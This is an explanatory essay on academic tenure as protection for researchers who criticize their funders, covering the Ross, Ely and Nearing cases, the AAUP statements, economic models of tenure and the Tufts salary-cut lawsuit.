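# Tenure and job security as protection for researchers who criticize their funders

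## What tenure is and what it was created to prevent

Tenure is an academic appointment without an end date, which a university can terminate only for stated causes and after a hearing. American professors began to press for it as a general rule early in the twentieth century because a funder who disliked a researcher's conclusions could have a say in whether the researcher was paid the next year. For example, if an economist on a one-year contract argued in public that cities should own their street railways, a university funded by a railroad fortune could let the contract run out without accusing the economist of anything.

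The funder may also be a foundation, a company or a government. Any penalty a researcher suffers for a finding or an opinion counts as retaliation, whether it is a dismissal or a withheld grant. How easily a funder can retaliate depends a good deal on the terms of the researcher's job. The usual terms are roughly these, ordered from the easiest job to end to the hardest.

| Appointment | What it is | What it takes to end it |
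|---|---|---|
| At-will employment | The US default for ordinary jobs | A decision by the employer, on any day, for any lawful reason or none |
| Soft money | Salary that comes from grants the researcher must keep winning, outside the institution's own budget | A grant application that fails |
| Fixed-term contract | A job that ends on a set date unless the employer renews it | Waiting for the date |
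| Tenure track | The probationary years, about six or seven in the United States, that end in tenure or departure | A decision against renewal or against tenure |
| Tenure | An appointment without an end date | A stated cause and a hearing |

The order is only rough. Soft money describes where the pay comes from, so it can combine with any of the other terms. A tenured professor who lives mostly on grants can easily lose that income, even though the title is hard to take away. A fixed-term contract may protect its holder quite well until it expires, since an employer usually needs a reason to break it. The terms in the upper rows matter well beyond universities, and most AI safety researchers work under them.

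### Edward Ross at Stanford

American tenure grew out of disputes between professors and the donors who funded their universities or the lay trustees who legally governed them. The most famous dispute concerned Edward A. Ross, an economist who came to Stanford in 1893. Ross loudly criticized the railroad industry between 1896 and 1900, according to Stanford University (2023). The Stanfords had made their money in railroads, and Jane Stanford was the university's surviving founder.

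Professors at Stanford had no tenure and worked on contracts that the university renewed each year, according to Stanford Magazine's *Watch Your Words, Professor* (2015). The president, David Starr Jordan, thought this prudent for a young institution with shaky finances. In 1896 Ross campaigned for the Democratic presidential candidate and for "free silver", a plan to expand the money supply that banks and railroads opposed. Jane Stanford asked Jordan to get rid of him, but Jordan instead moved Ross from the chair of economics to a new chair of social science and renewed his contract.

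The truce lasted until May 1900, when Ross told a labor meeting that Asian immigration would lower American living standards. The speech was racist even in its reasoning, and in it he said it would be better to "turn our guns upon every vessel bringing Japanese to our shores" than to let them land. Ross also spoke in favor of municipal ownership of street railroads. Jane Stanford called this his third outburst of partisanship and told Jordan that Ross had to go.

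Jordan argued with Mrs. Stanford for months. He tried to place Ross at Harvard, whose president replied that it would be a calamity for Stanford if people learned that a professor had left because she wished it. In October Jordan warned her that Stanford could not attract good men "if they believe their positions insecure", but she did not change her mind. The dates show how little a yearly contract requires of an employer. Three economists from Columbia, Yale and Brown reconstructed them in the Committee of Economists' *The Dismissal of Professor Ross* (1901). Stanford normally reappointed its professors in early May, but it did not reappoint Ross until June 2. On June 5 he gave Jordan a resignation, which Jordan kept until November 12 and then accepted "with great reluctance". Ross told the newspapers, and Jordan ended Ross's connection with the university at once.

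People have argued ever since about Jane Stanford's reasons, though both committees that investigated accepted that she had forced Ross out. A committee of alumni spent two months interviewing those involved, but not her, and concluded that Ross had endangered the university's reputation for political neutrality and that nobody had infringed his freedom of speech. The Committee of Economists found no evidence of incompetence, neglect of duty or bad character, and concluded that her objections were based at least partly on his opinions about silver, immigration and municipal ownership.

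Jordan's statements about Ross are hard to reconcile. In May 1900 he described Ross as one of the university's best teachers. In February 1901 he wrote to the economists that Ross was "not the proper man for the place he held" and declined to give details. In his private defense in *Ross Affair*, Jordan described the yearly reappointments as a probationary arrangement meant to let Ross withdraw quietly.

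The case is an untidy example of a funder punishing a critic, though it may be less untidy than it looks. *Freedom and the Farm* (Stanford Magazine, 2021) suggests that Ross's attack on Asian labor probably mattered most to Jane Stanford because that labor underpinned the railroad fortune. Her motive can't be settled now, but how Ross lost his job is much clearer. One person objected, and although the president formally held the power of appointment and disagreed with her for half a year, Ross lost his job without a hearing at which he could have answered a charge.

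When George Howard, who chaired the history department, condemned the dismissal in front of his class and refused to apologize, Jordan demanded his resignation. Several colleagues then resigned in protest, including Arthur Lovejoy, a young philosopher who later helped found the professors' association that wrote the American rules on tenure.

### Richard Ely and Scott Nearing

In 1894, six years before Ross left Stanford, the University of Wisconsin handled a similar quarrel differently. The state funded the university, and the accuser was a state official. Oliver Wells, the state superintendent of public instruction, sat on the university's governing board, the regents, by virtue of his office. He charged in *The Nation* that the economist Richard Ely encouraged strikes and taught socialism. The regents held a hearing from August 20 to 23 before about 200 people a day, according to Knutson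 (2019), in *Sifting and winnowing turns 125*. Ely denied every charge, and the regents cleared him unanimously. They declared in their report that an investigator should be "absolutely free to follow the indications of truth wherever they may lead". The regents' committee also censured Wells, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Wells, Oliver Elwin 1853*.

Unlike Ross, Ely faced definite charges and had a chance to answer them in public. His victory was narrower than the rhetoric suggests, though, because he denied Wells's accusations and the committee agreed that he was no radical. The principle would have faced a harder test if he really had encouraged a strike. In 1910 the regents censured Edward Ross, a sociologist who had since moved to Wisconsin, for telling his students where the anarchist Emma Goldman was going to speak.

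Scott Nearing taught economics at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and campaigned against child labor. According to Samuel Hughes in the university's alumni magazine, Nearing's chief enemy was apparently Joseph Grundy, a wool manufacturer who led the state's manufacturers' association and fought child-labor laws. Grundy also had influence in the state legislature, and the university was short of money and relied on the legislature's appropriations. In 1914 the trustees voted nine to five to promote Nearing to assistant professor, but they also sent him a new by-law specifying that such appointments lasted one year. In June 1915, after the students and most of the faculty had left for the summer, the university told him in a short letter that it would not renew his appointment. He was the only assistant professor whom the trustees dropped despite a favorable recommendation from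 the faculty.

The case allows a crude comparison between ranks. A full professor at Pennsylvania could not lose his post before the age of 62 without a trial, while an assistant professor could lose his without even a charge. Nearing's friends told a New York Times reporter, Thompson, that the university had other professors just as radical and that the trustees had picked the one they could easily dismiss. In *Both Sides of the Controversy That Has Raised a Storm*, Thompson was not wholly persuaded. Another radical, Clyde King, was also an assistant professor and had given the city's reform mayor advice that cost local corporations more than anything Nearing did, yet Thompson found no sign of a move against him. The trustees he spoke to complained about Nearing's manner and how often he got the university into the headlines. Nearing's rank therefore explains how the trustees could dismiss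 him without a trial better than it explains why they wanted to.

An investigating committee of the new professors' association had no such doubts and found that Nearing's dismissal infringed academic freedom (the freedom to research, publish, teach and speak as a citizen without punishment by the institution). According to the New York Times' *Professors Assail Nearing Dismissal*, the committee based this finding on the trustees' own statement, which attributed the decision to criticism from outside the board. Much of that criticism was aimed at Nearing's economic teachings, or at what the critics took them to be. Pennsylvania's trustees later changed their by-laws, adopting a more orderly procedure for short appointments and giving firmer protection to full professors, who were already safer, by making the faculties responsible, up to the final step, for removing them.

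### The 1915 Declaration on trustees and donors

Lovejoy and the philosopher John Dewey had helped to organize the association that took up Nearing's case, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In January 1915 it authorized a committee to study academic freedom. The committee's members had firsthand experience of the subject. Its chairman, Edwin Seligman, and Henry Farnam had been two of the three economists who investigated the Ross affair, and Lovejoy and Ely were also members. The chairman received eleven complaints in the first year. The committee set out its reasoning in the AAUP's *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*.

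The committee accepted that a donor may endow an institution to spread a doctrine, and gave the example of a manufacturer who pays for a school to teach the advantages of protective tariffs. The trustees of such a proprietary institution must carry out the donor's terms, but it may not "sail under false colors". A university that asks the general public for money and respect has given up the right to run itself that way. Its trustees hold it in trust for the public and have no moral right to dictate what its professors conclude.

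From this the committee drew the unusual conclusion that professors, though appointed by trustees, are not "in any proper sense the employees" of the trustees. It compared professors to federal judges, whom a president appoints but cannot then instruct. In return, trustees are not responsible for what professors say, just as nobody assumes that a president agrees with every court ruling.

The committee saw donors and trustees as a risk because almost any question in economics or politics might affect their financial interests. Trustees tended to be men with large interests in private business, and benefactors and fee-paying parents came from the same prosperous class. The committee expected these groups to apply pressure, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unconsciously. State universities faced the opposite danger, since a legislature might punish opinions too conservative for the voters.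 The committee thought even the suspicion of influence did harm, because if the public has reason to think that professors echo the people who endow universities, it will stop listening to them, even when they are right.

The committee then made four practical proposals. A university should need a faculty body's consent before refusing to reappoint someone. Professors, associate professors and everyone else above the rank of instructor with ten years' service should hold permanent posts. Each university should state its grounds for dismissal in advance. And nobody should lose a post without written charges and a fair trial before a committee chosen by the faculty. The committee argued that other scholars, not trustees, should judge whether an opinion is the product of competent and honest inquiry, but it did not claim that professors may say anything they like.

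The committee divided academic freedom into research, teaching, and speech outside the university, but set research aside because it judged that freedom to be safe almost everywhere. It was thinking of professors like Ross and Nearing, university employees who got into trouble for their public lectures. This omission matters a good deal for researchers who criticize their funders. All four proposals restrain the university as an employer, but an outside funder can still read a paper and decline to pay for the next one.

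### What the 1940 Statement promises

Professors wrote the Declaration for other professors. Its successor, the AAUP's *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), carried more weight because university administrators also agreed to it. The AAUP negotiated it with the Association of American Colleges over six years, and American universities still take their basic rules from it. The statement gives tenure two purposes. The first is freedom of teaching, research and outside activity. The second is "a sufficient degree of economic security to make the profession attractive" to able people. Professors and universities have since gone to court over how much pay that phrase protects.

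Under the Statement, a new academic serves a probationary period of at most seven years, counting full-time service at other institutions. A university that does not intend to keep someone must give at least a year's notice before the period ends. After probation the appointment is permanent, apart from retirement for age, and the university may end it only for adequate cause or because of financial exigency, a financial emergency that the university must be able to show is genuine.

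A dismissal for cause should go before both a faculty committee and the governing board. If the facts are in dispute, the accused professor receives the charges in writing, may bring an adviser, and has a right to be heard by everyone who judges the case. There must be a full stenographic record. If the charge is incompetence, other scholars must testify. A tenured professor dismissed for reasons other than "moral turpitude" should still receive at least a year's salary. These rules also cover researchers who do no teaching, if they belong to an academic institution.

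The Statement leaves "adequate cause" undefined, which gives a determined university some room to interpret it. The AAUP and the college association partly narrowed that room in their 1970 comments, which adopt the rule that an opinion expressed as a citizen is no ground for dismissal unless it clearly demonstrates unfitness for the post. Teachers on probation are less protected. They formally have the same academic freedom as everyone else, but a university can get rid of one by declining to renew the appointment, as Pennsylvania did with Nearing, and the teacher must then show that an opinion was the reason.

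### How many academics have tenure

Most American academics do not have these protections. According to AAUP figures that Colby (2025) compiled from federal data in *Data Snapshot*, about 23 percent of faculty were tenured in fall 2023, down from about 39 percent in 1987. Tenured and tenure-track faculty together made up 32 percent, down from 53 percent in 1987. Nearly half of all faculty now work part time.

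Universities have mostly added posts outside the tenure system rather than abolished tenured ones. Between 2002 and 2023, the number of full-time tenured professors rose by about 6 percent, to roughly 273,000, while the number of full-time academics outside the tenure system rose by about 65 percent. About 85 percent of these full-time, non-tenure-system academics have renewable annual or multiyear contracts, as Ross did.

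The share depends heavily on which staff are counted. At the universities with the most research, 36 percent of faculty have tenure and another 12 percent are on the tenure track. The teachers' union NEA (2026) gives a higher combined figure of 61 percent for public research universities in 2024–25, apparently because it leaves out part-time staff. Colby counts nonmedical staff who teach, or who combine teaching with research, so his figures mostly omit people employed purely for research, who are the most likely to depend on soft money.

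The Education Reform Act 1988 removed tenure in Britain. It created University Commissioners to rewrite universities' internal rules so that every university could dismiss academics for redundancy as well as for good cause. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted on or after November 20, 1987, so academics who already had tenure kept it only if they did not take a promotion or a new appointment. Parliament also required the commissioners to have regard to academics' freedom "within the law to question and test received wisdom" and to voice unpopular opinions without endangering their jobs or privileges. The law thus forbids a university to dismiss an academic for an opinion but allows it to decide that it needs fewer people in that academic's department. A critic who is made redundant has to show that the redundancy was a pretext.

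## The argument that a secure post frees a researcher to criticize a funder

People who defend tenure as protection for critics usually rely on a short argument.

1. Work that a funder does not want carries a penalty for the researcher's career.
2. A secure post removes the penalty.
3. The researcher wants to do the work.
4. So the work gets done.

A researcher faces a penalty only if someone who controls their job or money notices the work, dislikes it and is willing to act. But researchers respond to the penalty they expect, so a funder who would never retaliate can still silence people who think it would. Lorne Carmichael, an economist at Queen's University in Ontario, gave an example of mild pressure in *University tenure* (2001), a debate with the anthropologist Hymie Rubenstein in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. He wrote that as a professor he could publish a letter attacking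 the finance minister, but if he worked for a bank or the finance department, the same letter would bring a visit from someone stressing the importance of a unified position. Nobody loses a job in his example, but the visit would probably be enough to discourage such letters.

A secure post can protect a researcher only from penalties that come through the job. The case that it protects against dismissal is strong. Brown and Kurland (1990), in *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom*, point out that the university has to prove its case against a tenured professor. The usual grounds are incompetence or dishonesty in teaching or research, neglect of duty, and personal conduct that seriously impairs the professor's work. An unwelcome opinion does not easily fit any of these, although universities in the McCarthy era stretched "dishonesty" to cover Communists. Both men had long worked with the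 AAUP, so they were hardly neutral, but they also cited two critics whose books, published in 1990, attacked what tenured professors were doing to the universities. Both critics seemed to accept that nobody could remove these professors.

A secure post does not protect a researcher from losing a grant or missing out on a job offer. Ruscio and Kelly-Woessner (2007) note that professors weigh job security against several other career goals, including the chance to move elsewhere.

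The researcher must also want to criticize the funder, and Rubenstein is right that a secure post does nothing for someone who doesn't. He thought the usual defense of tenure contradicted itself, because it presents professors as fearless defenders of free inquiry who are too timid to speak without a job for life. He listed great thinkers who managed without tenure, among them Newton, Darwin and Marx, and concluded that intellectual freedom depends on courage. But Newton held an endowed chair at Cambridge for more than thirty years, Darwin lived on family money, and Marx lived largely on Engels's. A list of people who spoke out also cannot show how many others kept quiet.

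### An invented example

Suppose a researcher without tenure is deciding whether to publish a study that will embarrass a company that funds her laboratory. All the figures here are invented. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the university will dismiss her, which would cost her $450,000, and a 30 percent chance that the company will end a grant worth $200,000 to her. Her expected cost is

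0.10 × $450,000 + 0.30 × $200,000 = $45,000 + $60,000 = $105,000.

Tenure that worked perfectly would remove the researcher's $45,000 expected cost from dismissal but leave the $60,000 expected cost from losing the grant. Dismissal is the worse outcome, but losing the grant makes up more of the total expected cost because it is more likely.

Tenure changes her decision only if the highest cost she would accept to publish is between $60,000 and $105,000. If she would accept $150,000, she will publish without tenure, and if she would accept only $40,000, she will keep quiet even with it. This also resolves Rubenstein's contradiction, because the people whom tenure frees are neither fearless nor hopelessly timid.

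The result changes a good deal with the circumstances.

| Change to the example | Expected cost without tenure | Expected cost with tenure | Share that tenure removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $105,000 | $60,000 | 43% |
| She needs no grants | $45,000 | $0 | 100% |
| The chance of dismissal is 40% | $240,000 | $60,000 | 75% |
| She could soon find a similar job, so dismissal costs $50,000 | $65,000 | $60,000 | 8% |
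| She has a 60% chance of losing grants worth $500,000 | $345,000 | $300,000 | 13% |
| Tenure still leaves a 2% chance of dismissal | $105,000 | $69,000 | 34% |

Tenure most helps a researcher who faces a real chance of dismissal, would struggle to find another job and needs little outside money. That describes a historian or a theorist better than the head of a large laboratory. Rubenstein expected other universities to quickly hire anyone dismissed unfairly, and Edward Ross did find other posts after Stanford. But the prospect of another job protects a critic only if the other employers do not depend on the same funder. In a small field with one dominant funder, a critic who loses one job may be unable to find another.

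The arithmetic probably understates the value of tenure in one respect, because it equates a 10 percent chance of losing $450,000 with a certain loss of $45,000. Most people with a mortgage would pay more than $45,000 to avoid that risk. The arithmetic overstates the value of tenure for anyone on soft money, whose salary ends when the grant does.

### Why an employer would give up the power to dismiss

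Masten (2023) observes in *Faculty Privilege* that economists have generally doubted that academic freedom explains tenure. They have looked to incentives and risk instead. Three of their models are useful here because each gives an employer a selfish reason to limit its own future choices. None includes a funder who dislikes a correct result, so the models support the argument for protecting critics only indirectly.

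In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a worker employed for two periods. In each period the worker can idle, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method at first seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but a single success would make it seem more likely to. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success would raise the worker's estimate of the new method's chance of success to 70 percent. The new method is then worth trying if its initial estimated chance is at least about 42 percent, because the worker can keep using it after a success and return to the conventional method after a failure.

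The employer sees only the results, so paying for early success gives the worker a reason to play safe. The cheapest contract that encourages exploration therefore pays nothing for early success and pays well for later success. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for an early failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

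In this model, the threat of dismissal discourages idling but also pushes workers toward the conventional method. When the main danger is that a worker will choose that method, the employer does best to promise to keep people it would later prefer to dismiss. A series of short contracts may not work at all, because rewarding early success leads workers to use the conventional method and rewarding early failure leads them to idle. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of the longer commitment.

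In Manso's model, however, the employer wants the project to succeed and failure is bad luck, whereas a researcher who criticizes a funder gets into trouble when the project succeeds. The model gives an employer a reason to forgive a failed experiment, but no reason to forgive a sound study showing that its main donor misled the public. It does apply to the earlier stage of such work. An investigation of a funder's claims may take three years and find nothing, so a researcher on yearly contracts will avoid it, like any other project that is likely to fail. *Why do we tenure*, an economics paper that builds on Manso's work, goes a little further and counts arguing against popular or academic opinion among the risks that tenure should encourage. But the dangers it considers are ridicule and a lack of citations, not retaliation by a funder.

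Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants whose pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more than those on ordinary performance pay, and a comparison of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports this finding. They also explored more than participants on a fixed wage, which complicates the argument for tenure because a guaranteed salary by itself is more like a fixed wage than like the scheme that encouraged the most exploration. Tenured academics can still earn promotions and prizes for late success, but those who criticize a funder may be less likely to receive them.

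*Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael 1988) gives a different reason for tenure, which is that it lets professors recommend strong candidates without risking their own jobs. A university's managers cannot judge candidates in most subjects, so a dean trained in mathematics has to ask the historians who is a promising historian. The budget also limits the number of posts. If the university dismissed its weakest professors, a historian who recommended someone brilliant might be recommending her own replacement. In *Policy Options*, Carmichael compared her to a baseball team's only shortstop, who will not help the team find a better one. A law firm avoids the problem because a good young lawyer brings in the fees that pay her salary.

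The argument may not require a job for life. *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered*, a 2010 post on a law blog, suggests that guaranteed contracts of about ten years would remove most of professors' fear of hiring better colleagues, and notes that departments have other reasons to hire well. Carmichael called his case for tenure "a limited one" and kept it separate from the freedom to criticize. In his model, the threat to a professor's job is a better colleague. Professors with tenure can safely hire an outspoken researcher, but the model includes no reason for them to want one. The model is also consistent with universities closing whole departments when money runs short, and a closure can end a critic's job without any accusation against the critic.

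*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) comes closest to the critic's situation because it models who chooses the research. In the model, an invention goes through a series of stages, all of which must succeed before anyone can sell the product. At each stage, scientists may prefer a practical line of work, which can advance the invention, or an alternative that does not. A company can order them to do the practical work, but scientists value the choice and want higher pay to give it up.

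A university pays a scientist R, which is what she could earn in another profession. A company pays R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay that would make up for doing the less attractive work and α is the chance that she would have chosen the practical work anyway. The company always gets practical work, while the university gets it only with probability α. When a drug worth $10 billion is one stage from completion, control is easily worth the higher wages. At the first of ten stages, success may be worth only about $10 million, because the drug will probably fail at a later stage. It can then make sense to pay $100,000 for a scientist who may work on something else rather than $200,000 for one who follows orders.

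On this account, academia is a promise to leave scientists in control, and tenure helps make that promise believable. Cater, Lew and Pivato, in *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment*, object that a company could also save on wages by granting its scientists the same freedom. Aghion and colleagues have a partial answer. Some companies do let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests, but a company sets the wage before it decides how closely to supervise, so it cannot commit itself to not interfering. It also has more reason to take control as a project nears completion, when an internal critic may learn the most damaging facts about a product that is about to go on sale.

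The model supports a critic's freedom to choose a question, but its scientists use that freedom to pursue puzzles they enjoy, and their answers harm nobody. The university's promise of freedom also does not bind an outside funder. The critic pays for this freedom through a lower academic wage, which is the reason the arrangement makes economic sense.

### Objections in principle

Tenure may come too late, because researchers spend the whole tenure track trying to satisfy the people who will decide whether they get it. The historian Alan Charles Kors has long held that this teaches timidity, according to Minding the Campus' *A Small-c Conservative (Lukewarm) Defense of Tenure* (2010). The prospect of tenure also gives junior researchers more to lose. Suppose the researcher in the example were on the tenure track, and losing her job would cost her $900,000 because it ended her chance of a permanent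 post. Her expected cost would rise from $105,000 to $150,000. Rubenstein adds that a job for life attracts cautious people.

The religion scholar Mark C. Taylor said that in almost 40 years of teaching he had not known a single person who became more willing to speak out after tenure. The philosopher Brian Leiter replied, in *Mark C Taylor Is a Menace* (2010), that he could think of at least half a dozen in 17 years. Leiter's cases are enough to refute a claim that tenure never has this effect, but they don't show how often it does. Surveys are a better guide to that than either man's memory.

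Some trial period is hard to avoid because the commitment is so large. Brown and Kurland estimated in 1990 that a 35-year appointment starting at $40,000 would cost a university about $2 million. They also noted that civil servants, police officers and schoolteachers rarely wait more than three years for their own form of tenure, so the trial could be shorter. A proposal quoted in *Does Tenure Undermine Academic Freedom?* would instead give new staff seven years of near-total protection and then take it away. This would help people who plan to leave anyway, but everyone else would know that a funder could hold their third-year publications against them in the eighth year. An institution that specifically wants a critic could more simply appoint an established one directly to a secure post.

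Colleagues may be as great a threat as funders. Rubenstein thought that most academics follow whatever school of thought is in fashion. In nearly every Canadian case he knew of, he wrote, tenured staff met an attack on a colleague's academic freedom with "a deafening silence". They also decide whom to hire and recommend for tenure, so they have many chances to keep a dissenter out. Carmichael replied in Policy Options that abolishing tenure would make this worse. Rubenstein wanted to be rid of the postmodernists, and Carmichael asked what would happen if they fired him instead. Colleagues can still shun a tenured critic, but it is much harder for them to have that critic dismissed.

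That reply is less reassuring where everyone in a field depends on the same funder. Colleagues who worry about their own grants have a reason to discourage a critic even if the funder never complains. Carmichael, making a different point, wrote that many established Canadian scholars opposed a federal program to recruit outstanding researchers because they feared more competition for grants. Most of them presumably had tenure, but they still acted to protect their grants.

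Job security also protects people who do very little. Rubenstein reported that Canadian universities dismissed only about 15 of some 20,000 tenured professors between 1984 and 1994, and he took this as a sign that they tolerated idleness. Cater and colleagues cite a 1989 American survey in which 4.7 percent of tenured faculty at doctoral universities, and 36.4 percent at other institutions, reported no publications in two years and no current research. Rubenstein quoted a line comparing tenure to "giving people a Rolls-Royce so that they can use the cigarette lighter", meaning that it is an extravagant way to protect speech.

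Cater and colleagues reply that a university may do best to demand a lot of research from new professors and none from established ones. In their model, students choose a university partly for the research records of its staff, so old discoveries continue to bring in tuition. A university that dismissed everyone who had a few bad years would lose that income. Complete idleness also seems to be rare at research universities. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Tenure and Research Trajectories* that only a tiny fraction of American faculty stop publishing after tenure, although those who continue produce more novel work and fewer highly cited papers.

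The better reply, for researchers who criticize funders, is that low output can be a pretext for dismissal. If a university could dismiss professors for low output, a funder could withdraw a critic's grant and wait for the university to dismiss the critic once output fell. A rule that protects an idle professor also protects one whose laboratory has just lost its money. The rule still has a cost, since an institution that creates a secure post for a critic may end up paying someone who stays silent for decades.

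The hardest objection to answer is that a funder can decline to pay for a question in the first place, which involves no retaliation. Aghion and colleagues show how this can happen without any ill will. Suppose a company owns an idea with two possible uses, one two stages from the market and the other five. It may put all its scientists on the nearer project and ignore the other, even if the distant project would be worth more at university wages. A funder who expects an embarrassing answer has one more reason not to fund the question. In the invented example, the study would then not exist, even though the researcher would have no grant to lose over it and no penalty to fear.

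A secure salary is a partial answer because it pays for the researcher's time, and some criticism needs little else. An economist can reanalyze published figures, and a lawyer can read a contract. But a researcher who needs a laboratory or expensive equipment also needs research money that the funder cannot withdraw. Even with that money, a researcher who needs the funder's confidential records could be refused them.

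## Checking what a secure appointment guarantees

Tenure has no standard legal meaning in the United States. Each university defines it in its contracts with professors, and the definition can differ even between a university's medical school and its history department. A researcher who wants to know whether a post would protect her from an angry funder therefore has to read the contract, which usually consists of several documents.

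In March 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts examined such a set in a case that eight tenured scientists had brought against Tufts University. Tufts had cut their pay, hours and laboratory space because they brought in too little grant money, but it had not dismissed anybody. That makes the opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Henry H. Wortis & others v. Trustees of Tufts College*, useful to anyone checking what a post guarantees.

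### The documents to read

The offer letter usually contains the most numbers. When Tufts hired the biologist Brent Cochran, it offered him $70,000, of which it would pay half, plus a laboratory and start-up money. It told Emmanuel Pothos that it would pay his whole salary in the first year and 60 percent in the second, and that from the third year he should cover at least half from grants. Tufts did not explain in the later tenure letters whether these terms still applied. A researcher who needs a term of the offer to last should ask the university to repeat it in the tenure letter.

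Tenure letters can be very short. In 1970 and 1976 Tufts appointed two of the scientists "without limit of time", subject to its bylaws and policies, and wrote almost nothing else about the terms. None of the tenure letters before the court mentioned cuts to pay, hours or space. A university may later argue that the harmless-looking reference to policies covers ones nobody had thought of at the time.

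The faculty handbook normally defines tenure and sets the rules on dismissal. At Tufts both sides agreed that the handbook was part of the contract, but a researcher can't count on that. Benjamin Edelman sued Harvard after its business school denied him tenure, arguing that the school had departed from its own written review procedure. Edelman's *Appellate Briefing Complete* (2026) reports that the judge held that the procedure was not an enforceable contract, and that Edelman has appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Harvard Ex-Professor, Called Web Sheriff, Loses Tenure Case* (2026) concludes from the case that courts leave universities broad discretion over tenure unless the universities have made clear written promises.

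It also helps to keep dated copies of the handbook. The Tufts court did not have the versions in force when each scientist received tenure, so it had to assume that the current wording applied to all of them.

A medical school's compensation plan is the most likely place to find how much of a researcher's salary must come from grants. The school may adopt that plan long after it grants the researcher tenure. Henry Wortis, the first-named plaintiff in the lawsuit against Tufts, had held tenure for 33 years when Tufts adopted its first such plan.

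The grant agreement also matters, although the researcher is often not a party to it, because funders commonly make grants to the university. She should find out whether the funder can end the grant early, whether it can delay or review publications, and whether the grant can pay her own salary. She should also ask who keeps the equipment. Tufts owned everything its scientists bought with their grants.

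### How Tufts tied tenured pay to grants

Until 2009 Tufts had no formal policy of cutting a tenured scientist's pay for lack of grants. That July the medical school began to calculate the share of each salary that grants had covered over three years. If the share was 15 percent or less, the school could, after a review, cut the salary by a quarter or reduce it to the base rate for the scientist's rank. Tufts cut the pay of some of the eight under this plan, or told them it would, and none of them went to court.

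In 2016 the school made laboratory space depend on "indirect costs", the part of a grant that reimburses a university for expenses such as buildings and waste disposal. Scientists had to recover these costs at the rate that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, would pay. In 2017 the school required tenured scientists to cover half their salaries from outside sources. If they fell short, it could cut their base salary by up to 10 percent a year. It could also cut their hours each year by up to a quarter of a full-time post, until they reached half time.

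| Scientist | Tenured in | Salary before | Salary after | Cut | Appointment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortis | 1976 | $190,176 | $97,047 | 49% | 50% of full time |
| Theoharides | 1991 | $210,728 | $115,216 | 45% | 75% |
| Yee | 1998 | $139,387 | $77,220 | 45% | 60% |
| Pothos | 2009 | $114,000 | $71,165 | 38% | 65% |
| Soto | 1994 | $214,569 | $149,943 | 30% | 85% |
| Greenblatt | 1992 | $201,499 | $159,200 | 21% | 100% |
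| Malamy | 1970 | $152,324 | $147,800 | 3% | 100% |
| Cochran | 1993 | No cut | No cut | 0% | 90% |

The two kinds of cut multiply. Theoharis Theoharides's figures fit three successive cuts of 10 percent combined with a move to three-quarter time:

$210,728 × 0.9³ × 0.75 = $115,216.

His hours fell by 25 percent, but his pay fell by 45 percent. Wortis's pay fell roughly in line with his hours.

Several of the scientists first complained inside the university, and a board of faculty members heard them over five days in 2018. The board accepted that the medical school had a $6 million deficit and could link pay to grants, and it found no right to laboratory space. But it concluded that if a professor taught well and made a reasonable effort to win grants, her full-time salary should not fall below the 25th percentile for private medical schools in the Northeast. It would allow the school to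 cut her hours to no less than three-quarter time.

Tufts's president, Anthony Monaco, rejected the salary floor, objecting that it would entitle every full professor to $164,250 a year regardless of performance. He also told the school to make clear that trying to win grants was not enough. The scientists had a full hearing and persuaded the board on their main point, but the board could only make recommendations. A researcher reading a handbook should therefore check who makes the final decision after a hearing.

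Under the revised 2019 plan, a professor who spent four years in a row below three-quarter time and also failed to meet other expectations could face proceedings to revoke tenure. The pay rule could eventually lead to the dismissal that tenure is supposed to prevent.

### Why the court treated salary and space differently

The scientists sued in December 2019. They relied on the phrase "economic security", which Tufts had copied into its tenure policy from the AAUP's 1940 Statement. Tufts replied that the phrase was an aspiration too vague to enforce, and in 2023 a lower court agreed.

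The high court disagreed, because judges try to give every word of a contract some meaning and Tufts had put the phrase into its definition of tenure. The court also reasoned that a ban on dismissal is worth little if the employer can cut the salary at will, writing that permanent tenure would seem "a hollow promise if it came without any salary commitment".

It was harder to decide how much security Tufts had promised, because the evidence was mixed. Tufts had no policy on salary cuts before 2009, which suggested that professors did not expect them. But the professors did not sue over the 2009 plan, a sign that they could accept a reduction of up to a quarter. The court therefore sent the salary claims to trial, where each side could bring evidence about customs at Tufts and at other medical schools.

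The court also doubted Tufts's argument that the handbook's general reference to university policies brought the new pay plans into the old contracts. It thought it "far from clear" that such wording could include future policies that undermined rights professors already had. That is encouraging for people who hold tenure now, but the court did not settle the question.

Small differences in wording can change the result. A New York court had found no enforceable promise in New York University's reference to economic security, partly because the handbook Placed it in a discussion of the reasons for tenure, separate from the rules for obtaining it. The Massachusetts judges found that decision unpersuasive, but they also noted that Tufts had placed the phrase differently. A professor at Northwestern University lost his case after accepting a post with a "zero-base salary", meaning that the university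 itself promised to pay him nothing. Another court had found that the 1940 Statement did not protect a professor who was refused a raise, so inflation may still reduce the real value of a salary that can't be cut.

The court ruled for Tufts on laboratory space without holding a trial. Everyone accepted that tenure did not entitle a scientist to a particular laboratory, but the scientists argued that economic security and academic freedom together protected the space they already used. The court answered that losing space differs in kind from losing pay, and that the freedom to choose one's research does not include free use of an expensive, university-owned room. It quoted an earlier New York ruling that tenure cannot be "the wellspring of every conceivable academic amenity".

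Tufts had also kept other space available and promised the necessary resources in every grant application. This satisfied the court, but it would only partly help a researcher who criticizes her funder. If the funder drops her and she loses her laboratory as a result, she can get the resources back by finding another funder, which she may be unable to do.

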